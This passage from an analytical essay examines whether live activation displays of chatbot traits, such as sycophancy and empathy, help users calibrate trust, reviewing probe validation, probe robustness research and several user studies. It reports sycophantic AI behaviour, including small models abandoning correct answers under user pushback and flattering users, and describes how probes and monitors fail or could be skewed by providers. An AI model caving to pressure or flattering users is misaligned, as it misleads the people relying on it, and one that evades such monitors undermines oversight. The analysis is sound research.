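The benchmark was therefore the level of a trait that a prompt requested, not the behaviour users met in conversation. Every validation input contained an instruction to be, for instance, highly sycophantic, and the score may partly reflect that instruction, which is absent when a chatbot drifts. The validation also used single questions, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues found that only 1% of the most severe sycophancy failures came in the first reply. A high $R^2$ shows that the score can separate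 a chatbot told to flatter from one told to be blunt, but not that the score will rise at the turn where an ordinary assistant starts to give in.

The fit also looks better than it would in use because the validation prompts cover a wide range of levels. If all ten levels are equally common, an $R^2$ of 0.90 corresponds to a typical random error of about one level. Within a single conversation, a trait may vary much less. If its standard deviation were one level, compared with 2.9 across the validation prompts, and the error stayed the same, $R^2$ would fall to about 0.52.

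Two smaller choices may also have raised the figure. The researchers read activations from layer 11 because it gave the best average fit on these same data, and half of the questions came from the set they had used to build the vectors.

A second test came closer to real use. The researchers simulated conversations with messages written to bring out each trait and measured how far the score moved after each message. They tested both a plain assistant and a chatbot whose system prompt invited role-play.

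| Trait the message was meant to elicit | Change in score, assistant | Change in score, role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Roboticness | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Sophistication | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Romanticness | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Toxicity | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Every score moved in the intended direction, but the sycophancy score moved least. Either the messages didn't make Llama more sycophantic, or they did and the score barely changed. The researchers didn't compare the scores with ratings of the replies, so it's unclear which explanation is right.

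The small shift matters because the display highlights whichever trait changed most since the previous turn. If a message makes the chatbot a little more sycophantic and a lot warmer, the user will see an alert about empathy. A better validation would be to have people rate the replies in real conversations, then compare their ratings with the scores shown just before each reply. This should be possible with data from the 2026 trial, which recorded both scores and transcripts.

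### Reading one token before the reply

The trait vectors come from activations averaged over whole responses, but the score uses the activation at a single token, the last one before the response begins. The validation suggests that the vectors still work at that token when a system prompt sets the trait. It does not establish whether the activation there also indicates that a model is about to give in to pressure.

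Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged the answers, for example by claiming to be an expert. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%. They then took the activations at the last token before the second answer and subtracted the average for replies that held firm from the average for replies that gave in.

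The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of giving in scores higher than a randomly chosen case of holding firm. Guessing gives 0.5. In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen, the direction reached 0.81 on the cases used to build it, but only 0.53 on questions left out of the calculation. With over a thousand dimensions and only a few dozen examples, a direction can separate almost any two groups used to build it. With more data, the held-out figures were 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 minimum set in advance for a usable direction.

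The same method could tell perfectly whether the user had pushed back, with an AUROC of 1.0 in both models. The last token therefore held clear information about what the user had done but little about what the model would do next. A sycophancy score with this weakness would rise whenever a user objected, even when the chatbot was about to keep its answer. It would look useful in a quick demonstration, because giving in usually follows an objection, but it would then cause disuse by warning people off sound replies.

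This result doesn't refute the 2026 display, which uses a larger model and a vector built from many more responses. Aamir and Bin Adil point out that the information might be in other parts of the model or take a form that a single direction can't capture. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) provides some support for the second possibility. Its nonlinear predictors of how strongly reasoning models favoured the user's view had an $R^2$ 1.7 to 4.1 times that of linear ones.

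A single score may also combine behaviours that should be measured separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that steering a model along a direction for sycophantic agreement barely changed its genuine agreement. Designers could therefore aim to score agreement with false claims, which would be more useful to someone checking a medical answer than a general measure of how pleasing the chatbot is.

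### Topic and length

A trait score can change for reasons unrelated to the trait. Karny and colleagues (2025) noticed that shorter system prompts produced larger scores even when the meaning was the same, and that they needed complete, punctuated sentences to get stable scores. They suggested that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but the score uses only the last token, so the cause remains unclear. They required participants to write prompts of at least 100 characters with proper grammar.

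Every system prompt in the 2026 validation had three sentences, so it couldn't test whether prompt length affects the scores. But people often send a chatbot fragments such as "ok but why". If length or punctuation affects a live score, the display could appear to show a change in the chatbot when only the user's typing has changed.

Topic is harder to separate from the trait being measured. A message about a bereavement raises an emotional subject and invites an empathetic reply, so an empathy score that only tracked emotional language would still do well in many tests. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, address this with minimal pairs, examples that differ only in the words that decide the label. In their sycophancy data, a user makes a true claim about someone and the assistant agrees. In the paired example, the claim is false and everything else is the same. A probe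 can't separate these examples by tone or topic, but it also doesn't have to recognise flattery or an assistant that gradually gives in over ten turns.

### Long conversations

Tests on short inputs can badly overstate how well a probe will work on longer ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. A simple linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of these requests in short prompts, 63% in conversations of several turns and 99% in very long inputs. Averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage in a long text. The design the researchers selected missed only 3% in the very long inputs, but 26% in the multi-turn conversations. The live display uses a single token, so it avoids this dilution, but its makers haven't shown how its accuracy changes with input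 length.

A conversation can also change what a direction represents. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B's activations to separate true from false answers to simple yes-or-no questions. They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which the chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The classifier still worked on general science questions, but it reversed on questions about chakras, classifying false answers as true.

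The model's answers had changed too. It answered 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none of them after it. A truth display built on short chats could therefore have reassured a user just when the chatbot had become unreliable. The reversal was much weaker after stories that were clearly fiction. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the reading switched back and forth with the role.

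Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the activations reflect the role the model is playing. If so, a display of the chatbot's current role might work better than a display of truth. They tested factuality and ethics but not empathy or sycophancy, so it's unclear whether trait vectors reverse in the same way. The closest evidence is from Lu and colleagues, who found that drift sometimes moved back towards the assistant character in conversations about writing.

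Some probes still work on new material. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has mixed up details from its input. Without retraining, the probes detected errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material changed. When two of these changed at once, the probes still did better in five of the six models, but a long conversation can change all three.

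*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found larger losses, especially for long answers. Probes still worked when the researchers trained and tested them on the same kind of task, so the information was still there but related to the activations differently in each task. Training a display's probes on long, realistic conversations might therefore help more than using a cleverer formula.

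### Larger models

Both of the team's displays use models far smaller than the chatbots most people talk to. Larger models may be easier to read. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models with up to a million labelled examples each. For telling true statements from false ones, the error (1 minus AUROC) fell from 0.18 in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 in one with 72 billion. The larger model needed only 240 labels to get halfway from chance to its best result, compared with 8,200 for the smaller one.

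These probes were tested on examples of the same kind as their training data. Size had the opposite effect when the conversation itself changed the activations. Lampinen and colleagues found little reversal in a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, more at 12 billion and most at 27 billion. So a display for a large model might be more accurate in the laboratory but go further wrong in a long role-play. Its makers would have to test this separately for every model, because a vector or probe built for one model doesn't carry over to another. For closed models such as ChatGPT, only the developer has the activations needed for these tests.

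## Whether an activation reading is process information

Even when a trait score is accurate, the user has to work out what it is evidence of. Lee and See's three categories of information each support a different inference. A user who knows how a machine works (process) can often predict what it will do in a new situation. A user who knows only its record (performance) can expect similar results in similar situations, and one who knows what it is for (purpose) can avoid uses its designers never intended. An activation display may be closer to a forecast of what a chatbot will do, even though it seems to show how the chatbot works.

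### The case for process

A trait score comes from the activations, so it describes a stage in producing the reply. Karny and colleagues chose activations for this reason. Another language model's rating of the chatbot's text would cover only what the text contains. In their example, a chatbot puts agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, and nothing in the reply reveals it.

The software also has the score before the model starts to write. Unlike a record of past answers, the score describes the state from which the next answer will come.

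Users may also learn something about how the chatbot reacts. If the romanticness score rises after a user writes that she has been feeling lonely, she can learn that disclosing her feelings makes the model more romantic. She could use this rough rule linking input to behaviour in later conversations without the display.

Process also covers more than algorithms. Lee and See write that, with process information, a person trusts the agent rather than its specific actions, and infers its lasting qualities from what it does. They put integrity and sincerity under process when sorting the qualities that earlier researchers had linked to trust between people. A scale from sycophantic to honest measures something much like sincerity.

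### The case against

Process information is useful when it helps a person judge whether a method suits the task. A user who knows that a chatbot hasn't searched the web can tell that its figure for today's exchange rate is probably out of date, even if it has never given her a wrong answer before. She can't reason this way from a reading of "80% sycophantic", which identifies a tendency but not its cause or the parts of the reply it will affect.

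Suppose the software ignored the activations and instead had a second language model read the conversation and predict how flattering the next reply would be. The chart would look the same, and the user would use it the same way. If both methods were equally accurate, she would lose nothing by the change. Activations may well give better predictions, because they can hold information that is missing from the text, but then their advantage to her is accuracy, which is what people want from any forecast. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study likewise saw how confident the aid was and didn't need to know how it diagnosed ice.

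The six traits don't all fit one category either. Lee and See put congeniality under performance and concern for the other person under purpose, and empathy resembles both. A user may take a high empathy score to mean that the reply will be warm, which is a prediction about performance, or that the chatbot cares about her, which is a belief about purpose that the activations can't support.

A trait score is therefore process information by origin but works as a forecast, so people need to know how accurate it has been. The panel in Karny and colleagues' display shows how a score has changed during the conversation, but not how often a high score came before a flattering reply. Lee and See's advice to show past performance should apply to the score as well as to the chatbot.

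### What the colours and names add

The inner ring of the chart is green for traits the researchers consider desirable, such as empathetic and respectful. It is red for potentially harmful ones, such as toxic, sycophantic and romantic, and grey for matters of style, such as robotic and sophisticated. The researchers decided which traits serve a user, and the activations don't contain that judgement, so the colours are closer to purpose information than to process information.

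The display designers' choices are sensible for a general assistant but won't suit everyone. A novelist drafting a love scene may want a high romanticness score, and the makers of a companion app may have written a system prompt to produce one. In these cases, the red color reflects the designers' view of what a chatbot is for, but the user could mistake it for a sign of a fault in the chatbot.

The trait names also suggest more than the scores measure. The opposite of "sycophantic" on the chart is "honest", but a chatbot that doesn't flatter can still be wrong. For example, it could repeat an outdated tax threshold while scoring at the honest end of the scale.

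### What each kind of information asks of the user

Other information about a chatbot also requires an inference before the user can act on it.

| What the user sees | Category | What she has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Trait score | Process by origin, performance forecast in use | The score predicts the next reply, and the trait helps or harms her goal |
| Written reasoning | Process | The text reflects how the model reached its answer |
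| Confidence figure | Performance (forecast) | Answers with this figure are right about that often on questions like hers |
| Accuracy record | Performance (past) | Her question resembles the tested ones, and the chatbot hasn't drifted |
| System prompt | Purpose, and partly process | The model still follows its instructions at this turn |
| Published behaviour rules | Purpose | Training has made the model follow the rules |

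The system prompt falls into two categories because it states what the operator wants and is also part of the text the model continues. Published rules are less directly connected to the reply. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, presents a new version of the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The guidance now follows five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty.

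OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), so a user can't assume that ChatGPT will tell her whenever it is unsure. The rules may also be unclear in difficult cases, where she most needs them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader how to handle such cases.

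### Pictures of the user and of the system

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed showing chatbot users a model's internal state before such displays existed, in *The System Model and the User Model*, an essay they called tentative and untested. They hypothesize that neural networks contain interpretable models of parts of the world, and suggest that almost any dashboard should show two of these.

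The User Model is what the network represents about the person it is talking to, such as her age, gender or country of residence. Portuguese speakers can sometimes glimpse it, because the language often requires a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. In one conversation, ChatGPT used masculine forms until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. The System Model covers any internal feature that is relevant to the system's overall behaviour, such as whether it is producing fiction or fact. Viégas and Wattenberg avoid the term "self-model" because it might suggest consciousness.

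TalkTuner, the dashboard by Chen and colleagues, displays a User Model. It shows the model's top guess for each attribute, with a confidence percentage. Karny and colleagues describe their chart as a system model.

The difference matters for reliance because a user can check what a chatbot has assumed about her, but has no comparable way to check a score for sycophancy. If the display shows that the chatbot takes a 53-year-old Londoner for a teenager in Cleveland, she knows at once that its clothing advice may not suit her and its legal advice may apply to the wrong country. This display is process information in a fairly strict sense, because it exposes an assumption behind the answer.

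Karny and colleagues treat sycophancy as a trait of the system, but Viégas and Wattenberg discuss it under the User Model, since a chatbot that says what a user wants to hear must rely on some representation of what she wants. A display might therefore be more useful if it showed that representation. If a user saw that the chatbot had inferred she wanted praise, she could tell whether this was true and correct it if not.

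### How far the comparison with gauges holds

Viégas and Wattenberg argue that because cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers, a far more complicated machine like a chatbot should have instruments too. However, a cook can't tell from a thermometer alone whether her cake will rise. She also needs a recipe, which links the temperature to the result. Nobody has established a similar link between a sycophancy score and the chatbot's answers.

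Viégas and Wattenberg raise a similar problem in a later article, *Dashboards for AI* (2025). They point out that speedometers work with speed limits, and ask what limits people would accept for AI systems. They think it is hard to agree on limits before users have seen the readings. That is a fair argument for building displays, but it means that the first users will have to interpret them without agreed limits.

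Their other main example is the screen in a Tesla, which shows the cars and lanes the software has detected. At traffic lights, the cars on the screen sometimes jump between lanes, which reminds the driver that the software's detection is imperfect. The driver can look through the windscreen to see where the cars really are, but a chatbot user has no similar way to check a display of the chatbot's internal state.

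Imprecise instruments can still help. Chen and colleagues note that early fuel gauges swung wildly as the car moved but still let drivers see whether they had any fuel left. This works because the swings had little to do with the amount of fuel. A gauge that read full on every uphill road would have a more serious kind of error, as would a sycophancy score that only detected the user's objections.

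### From a score to a decision

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which covers research into the inner workings of neural networks, asserts that for end users "transparency into a network facilitates appropriate calibration of trust". It suggests dashboards that warn users when safety-relevant features become active. But there is a step missing between the reading and the trust. Lee and See define performance by the operator's goals, so the same behaviour can serve one user and fail another. A user who wants to reach her goal should follow a reply when

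$$P(\text{reply serves her goal} \mid \text{score, task}) > P(\text{she succeeds without it})$$

The display shows the score but neither of the two probabilities, and the probability on the left depends on what she is trying to do.

In the study by Karny and colleagues, the empathy score fell after one participant asked whether it is always wise to pay the maximum into an IRA, an American retirement account with tax advantages. The score was 0.08 when the software computed it from the system prompt alone. It was −0.65 after the question and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns.

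If the user wants to know how much she can pay in, this fall in the score gives her almost no evidence about whether the figure will be right. She may even prefer a drier answer. If she treats the loss of a green trait as a warning and rejects a correct figure, the display has caused disuse. But if she is filing a tax return for a husband who has just died, a cold reply could upset her or make her give up. The score is then relevant to one of her goals, though it still isn't evidence about the figure.

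Rising sycophancy while a user asks for a judgement on her business plan is more relevant, because she wants to know whether the plan is good and flattery would hide the answer. Even here, what she should do depends on the reply. Suppose half of all plans like hers are good. When the score is low, the chatbot praises 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. When the score is high, it praises 98% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. These invented rates give the following chances that her plan is good:

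| | Low sycophancy score | High sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| After praise | 82% | 55% |
| After criticism | 11% | 9% |

When the score is high, praise should barely move her from the 50% she started with. Criticism is still just as informative, because a chatbot inclined to flatter rarely criticises a good plan. If she trusted the chatbot less whenever the score was high, she would also discount criticism, which is what she most needs to hear. To do better, she would need to know roughly how often the chatbot praises good and bad plans at each score, and researchers would have to measure this separately for different tasks.

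She could also tell the chatbot that its sycophancy score is high and ask for a blunter answer. But her message becomes part of the text the model continues, so the next reading could change because she mentioned sycophancy, even if the judgement were no better. Viégas and Wattenberg see a related risk with a model that tries to cause harm. A reading protects people partly because the model may not have access to it, and they suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions.

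### When the provider controls the reading

Karny and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could misuse such a display. A company could subtly lower the sycophancy level shown, making users more inclined to believe a reply and making its product look safer than it is.

A provider could make its chatbot look better without displaying a false number. The display scales each score by the most extreme value from a set of simulated conversations, so running simulations extreme enough to double that value would turn a reading of 80% into 40%. The chatbot would be just as sycophantic, and the provider could truthfully say that the figure was a percentage of the most extreme value it had found. The provider could also leave out an embarrassing trait or colour it grey.

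Users who rely on the display therefore have to trust the provider as well as the chatbot. Lee and See treat whether someone has a motive to lie as a question of purpose. A company whose companion app earns more when people keep talking has a reason to lower the displayed romanticness score, and few users could detect the change.

Outsiders can check some displays. Karny and colleagues have published their code and data, and anyone can run the Llama model they used. For a closed model, an auditor would need access to the activations and to the choices behind the scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* predicts that auditors will use interactive tools of this kind to look for bias and safety problems. Auditors could also compare the readings users see with the replies that follow, which would expose a flattering scale even if every step of the calculation were correct.

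## The first user studies of activation displays

Before the 2026 trial, two studies had tested activation displays on people. TalkTuner's dashboard changed at every turn, but it showed what the chatbot assumed about the user. The chart in *Neural Transparency* showed the chatbot's own traits, but the software computed them from the system prompt before any conversation began. Neither display could show that a chatbot was drifting. People's reactions to the displays differed. Trust often fell in the TalkTuner study, but in the *Neural Transparency* study it ended higher among people who saw the chart.

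### TalkTuner

The approach began with TalkTuner, which Chen and colleagues built in 2024 to try out Viégas and Wattenberg's idea. Users can see and overrule the model's guesses about them, as Yida Chen explains on the web page *Demo of our TalkTuner system*.

If a user switches on the control for "male", the software pushes the model's activations towards its representation of a male user. She can then ask for a new answer to the same question. In Chen's example, the new answer recommends more masculine clothes. The harder the researchers pushed the model towards treating the user as upper-class, the more expensive the cars and New York apartments it recommended.

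Nineteen people tested the system in a within-subject study. Each used a plain chatbot, one with the dashboard, and one with the dashboard and its controls. Comparing each person's results across the versions removes differences between people, which helps when the sample is this small, but what people learn from one version carries over to the next. All the participants had degrees and most had technical backgrounds, so they probably found a reading of a model's internal state easier to understand than most chatbot users would.

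The guesses improved as the conversations went on, reaching 78% accuracy after six turns. That was modest for such a uniform group, but in interviews eight participants said they were surprised that the chatbot had formed an impression of them at all and that it was so accurate. Seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and eleven enjoyed it and wanted to use it again. These figures count only the people who raised each point, so we don't know how many of the others would have agreed.

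Participants trusted the chatbot more when its guesses about them were accurate. In Lee and See's terms, they inferred good performance from what they saw of the process. This inference is unreliable, because a chatbot can correctly represent its user as a young woman with a degree and still give her the wrong dose of a medicine. In a long conversation, the guesses improve as she writes more, so if she trusts the chatbot because they are accurate, her trust will tend to rise while its answers may be getting worse.

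The dashboard also helped participants find bias, such as the chatbot giving women shorter and less detailed answers than men. These discoveries often reduced their trust. By the standard of appropriate trust, this is the study's most encouraging result, because trust fell for a reason connected with the quality of the answers. It also shows why the accuracy of the chatbot's guesses about users is a poor basis for trust, since the chatbot has to guess a woman's gender correctly before it can give her a worse answer because of it.

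Chen and colleagues report that the system increased users' sense of control. The feeling had some basis, since the controls do change the answers. Unlike a display without controls, the system also lets a user run a small experiment, in which she keeps the question the same, switches the gender and compares the two answers. One comparison could mislead her, because a language model often answers the same question differently on a second try, but she can repeat it.

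Not everyone will want to use the controls. One participant thought someone with low socioeconomic status might be uncomfortable having to select "low". Such a user may therefore leave a wrong guess uncorrected and receive advice meant for someone richer.

Chen and colleagues did not count how often participants followed good and bad advice, so nobody knows whether those who lost trust also relied on the chatbot less.

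### Predicting a chatbot's traits

For *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues asked 80 people in the United States, aged 20 to 69, to design a chatbot to provide emotional support through difficult times. MIT Media Lab's *3 Questions* (2026) presents the study's tool as a way for everyday users to glimpse inside the network before their chatbot produces any text.

Each participant wrote a system prompt for Llama-3.2-3B and predicted the chatbot's behaviour on eight scales from 0 to 10, each running between opposite traits such as sycophantic and honest. They also rated their trust in the chatbot and their ability to foresee unintended behaviour. Then 42 of them saw a circular chart of the trait scores, while the other 38 saw a list of definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat. They could rewrite the prompt, but this erased the conversation. Afterwards they repeated the ratings of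 trust and foresight, and said whether they had achieved the character they wanted.

The researchers treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits and left out "toxic", which no prompt had activated. People's predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the remaining 15 traits. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. They also overestimated how funny and casual the chatbots would be, and underestimated how serious and formal. People made only two unflattering errors, both smaller, expecting the chatbots to be slightly less respectful and slightly more antisocial than the scores indicated.

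The total of 11 counts three scales twice, because honest and sycophantic are two ends of one scale, as are funny and serious, and casual and formal. Still, people misjudged at least one end of each of the eight scales.

The size of the errors is harder to interpret because it depends on the extreme prompts that set the scale for the scores. A participant who rates her prompt 8 for empathy, 60% of the way from the middle of the scale to the end, seems too optimistic if its score is 0.4. But if the highest-scoring extreme prompt had scored a third lower, her prompt would have scored 0.6 and her prediction would have been correct. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that their rating scale had only five steps on each side of the middle, which may have made the predictions look too extreme.

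Correlations avoid this difficulty because they stay the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. People's predictions correlated positively with the scores for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. So people had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more empathetic chatbots. In Lee and See's terms for trust, people's judgements had reasonable resolution but doubtful calibration. The errors about honesty and factuality are the least certain, because the scores for sycophancy and hallucination were among the weakest in the team's own validation.

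Participants made all these predictions before seeing the chart. After the chat, they rated how well they thought they could predict the chatbot's behaviour, but they did not predict the traits again. The study therefore shows that people without a display disagree with the scores, but it can't show whether a display would bring their predictions closer to those scores.

### The difference in trust

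After the chat, the people who had seen the chart reported more trust:

| | Without chart (38 people) | With chart (42 people) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | .042 |
| Arrived at the desired character (1 to 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | .315 |
| Different prompts written | 1.58 | 1.64 | .783 |
| Messages sent | 9.13 | 8.19 | .452 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the chart had no effect. The difference in trust is just under half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.46). The groups did not differ in their confidence about predicting unintended behaviour, and their final prompts had similar trait scores. People still liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05.

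Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart significantly increased trust, but the change in trust from before the chat to after it did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .437). They say the two groups followed similar trajectories to different endpoints, which is possible only if the groups started with different levels of trust.

The chart group reported more trust even before seeing a chart. This initial gap was not statistically significant (*p* = .193), but the reported test statistics put it at about 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 at the end. If the ratings were about as spread out before the chat as after it, the chart group began roughly 0.3 points ahead and finished 0.47 ahead. The chart's estimated effect is then less than 0.2 points, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.6.

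Of the four ratings that all participants gave after the chat, trust was also the only one that differed between the groups. If the chart had no effect and the ratings were independent, at least one of the four would still have a p-value below .05 about 19% of the time. The trust effect may be real, but this experiment gives only weak evidence for it.

Even if the rise in trust is real, it is an improvement by Lee and See's standard only if people trusted their chatbots too little before. The study can't show whether they did, because nobody assessed how good the chatbots' emotional support was. If a chatbot deserved a 5.3 on the same scale, for example, the chart would have moved people from trusting it slightly too little to trusting it slightly too much.

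The right response would also have varied from person to person, because each participant had designed a different chatbot. A useful chart would raise trust in the good chatbots and lower it in the bad ones, and these effects could cancel out in the average. One participant described something like a useful warning: they had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that the chatbot wasn't prioritising them, and then received false information. Another was proud that the character had delivered its messages exactly as the prompt specified. Comparing each person's change in trust with the scores on their chart would show which reaction was more typical.

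Karny and colleagues suggest that trust grew because people saw measurable evidence of how their prompts affected the model. They note that people did not become more confident in predicting its behaviour, and take this as a sign that the chart did not inflate people's sense of control. They may be right, but if people trust a chatbot more without feeling better able to predict it, the extra trust may come from the chart's appearance.

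The circular chart is tidy and symmetrical by design, and Lee and See report that cool colours and a balanced layout can induce trust. The study could have tested for this effect by showing a third group the same chart with another participant's scores. If that group's trust had risen just as much, the scores could not have been the reason.

Appearance can also help people trust a system appropriately. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, the brightness of each information source showed how reliable the source was, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. An activation display could similarly fade the traits it measures badly. In this study, hallucination would have been the faintest, giving users some warning not to rely too heavily on a reading of "truthful".

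The trust question was unusual. Before the chat, the researchers reminded participants that models can be sycophantic or honest and then asked whether they trusted the one they were about to use. This is quite different from asking whether the chatbot will help them achieve their goals. The study also did not measure reliance.

### Why the chart changed so little

Karny and colleagues expected the chart to affect how people designed their chatbots, and they offer several reasons why it apparently didn't. One is that the task was too easy. Most reasonable prompts for an emotional-support chatbot produce something acceptable, and participants may have given little thought to toxicity, sycophancy or hallucination. Both groups gave satisfaction ratings close to the top of the scale, which fits this explanation.

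But if that is the explanation, the number of prompts was a poor measure of the chart's value. A user whose chart matched her intentions had no reason to rewrite anything, and she would have lost the conversation and some of her ten minutes by doing so. A better test would be whether people revised more often when the chart conflicted with their intentions.

The team also thinks that one session may be too short for people to learn how to use the chart. Participants in both groups complained that ten minutes was not enough time to refine their chatbots. One person with the chart found small adjustments difficult because changing the prompt altered the character more than expected. Learning how changes in wording affect the character might take many attempts.

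Another possibility is that nothing prompted people to think about what the chart meant. Karny and colleagues suggest interrupting quick, automatic judgements with cognitive forcing functions, which could be as simple as short reminders to think critically. They also suggest highlighting the words in the prompt that influenced a score. This would give users something closer to true process information, because they could see why their chatbot scored high on sycophancy and which sentence to rewrite.

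These explanations all assume that the chart was useful and that something about the study hid its benefits. The study was also small, and with groups of this size it would have detected a change of 0.4 standard deviations in an outcome less than half the time. So the results make a large effect on behaviour unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

Karny and colleagues followed up the first explanation in a later trial with 246 people by including a role-play chatbot that was harder to predict, and the display's benefits were concentrated in chats with it. The display's alerts only partly test the idea about reflection, because a person can notice an alert without thinking about what it means. The trial was still a single sitting with two ten-minute chats, so the effect of longer practice remains untested. Trust rose significantly among people without a display and did not rise among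 those with one, which is another reason to doubt that such displays generally increase trust.

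## The 2026 trial of a live activation display

Karny and colleagues released the largest user study of an activation display in May 2026 and revised it in October. The trial compared a live display with a fixed chart and with no display, so it could test whether people gain anything from watching the readings change. People with a display rated the chatbot's traits closer to the trait scores, and the live version had a further advantage on one measure. It is harder to tell whether they also understood the chatbot better.

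### Two chats and three groups

The researchers recruited 246 adults in the United States, aged 18 to 76, through the online platform Prolific and paid them $7 each. Everyone had two ten-minute chats with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one sitting, on any subject they liked. The system prompt described a formal, compliant assistant in one chat and a bold, independent character willing to play any role in the other. The order varied between participants.

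Nobody saw a display in the first chat. For the second, the researchers assigned participants at random to one of three conditions:

- **No display** (81 people): a list of the six traits with short definitions, as in the first chat.
- **Fixed chart** (85 people): a chart of the trait scores computed from the system prompt alone, which stayed the same throughout the chat.
- **Live display** (80 people): the same chart, updated at every turn, with a panel showing the history of a chosen trait and alerts about changes.

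The main comparisons use only the second chat. All three groups had the same practice by then, so practice can't explain a difference between them. The display groups also had a short lesson in reading the chart before the first chat. But the three groups' ratings did not differ significantly in that first chat, so the lesson alone probably made little difference.

After each turn, the live display's software found the trait that had changed most since the previous turn and posted a message naming it as a "behavioral swing". The matching segment of the chart, the latest dot in the history panel and the user's own message all began to pulse. The published rule sets no minimum size for a swing, so an alert could appear even when every trait had barely moved. Because the live group got the updates, the history and the alerts together, the trial can't show which of them mattered.

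### How the trial scored people's ratings

Before each chat, participants read the system prompt one sentence at a time and answered a question about whether the chatbot had to obey the user. They then predicted its behaviour on six scales from −10 to +10, such as unempathetic to empathetic. After the chat they rated the same six traits again. The researchers divided the ratings by ten, which put them on the same range as the trait scores, and calculated each person's rating error:

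$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}(r_t - s_t)^2}$$

Here $r_t$ is the person's rating of trait $t$ and $s_t$ is the trait score. Squaring the gaps makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. An error of 0.6 means a typical gap of 6 points on the original scale.

The trait scores changed during the chat, so the researchers compared the ratings with three scores: the initial score, which came from the system prompt alone; the final score, from the last turn; and the average over all turns. They regard the average as the best match for the rating people gave after the chat.

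In the first chat, before anyone had a display, the predictions had an average error of 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-play character. After ten minutes of conversation, people's ratings were further from the same initial scores, with errors of 0.63 and 0.71. The errors were about the same against the average scores (0.64 and 0.69) and larger against the final ones (0.70 and 0.73). The paper also gives a mean error of 0.33, about half as large, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. The differences between groups are therefore more reliable than the absolute level of error.

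### What the displays changed

The table shows the results for the second chat. Each effect (*d*) is a difference in rating error in standard deviations, and a negative value means the display reduced the error.

| Rating and reference score | Any display compared with none | Live display compared with fixed chart |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the chat, initial score | −0.49 (*p* < .001) | Not significant |
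| Rating after the chat, initial score | −0.34 (*p* = .013) | Not significant |
| Rating after the chat, final score | −0.35 (*p* = .009) | Not significant |
| Rating after the chat, average score | −0.36 (*p* = .008) | −0.32 (*p* = .037) |

The largest effect is the least informative because people in the display groups made their predictions with the chart beside the form, and the chart showed the scores that the researchers used as the reference. The live and fixed groups had the same chart at that point, so there was no reason to expect a difference between them.

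Participants used the chart surprisingly little. The spread of ratings in the first chat implies a standard deviation of about 0.17, so an effect of 0.49 standard deviations lowers the error by only about 0.08. Someone who copied the chart exactly would have had almost no error. Most participants must have misread the chart, failed to connect it with the sliders, or preferred their own reading of the system prompt.

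The main measure compared ratings after the chat with the average scores. On this measure, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations equals about 0.06, or a little over half a point on a scale where people were typically wrong by 6 or 7 points. Combined, the two comparisons put the live display about 0.52 standard deviations ahead of no display and the fixed chart about 0.20 ahead. With groups of this size, the margin of error on each figure is about 0.3. The live display's benefit is therefore fairly secure statistically, while the fixed chart may have had no effect on this rating.

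The displays also did not improve sign accuracy, the share of traits for which a person chose the same side of the scale as the final score. Sign accuracy was about 52% in the first chat, close to guessing, and did not differ between the three groups in the second (*p* = .67). So the displays moved people's ratings closer to the scores but did not help them tell, for example, whether a score was on the empathetic or the unempathetic side.

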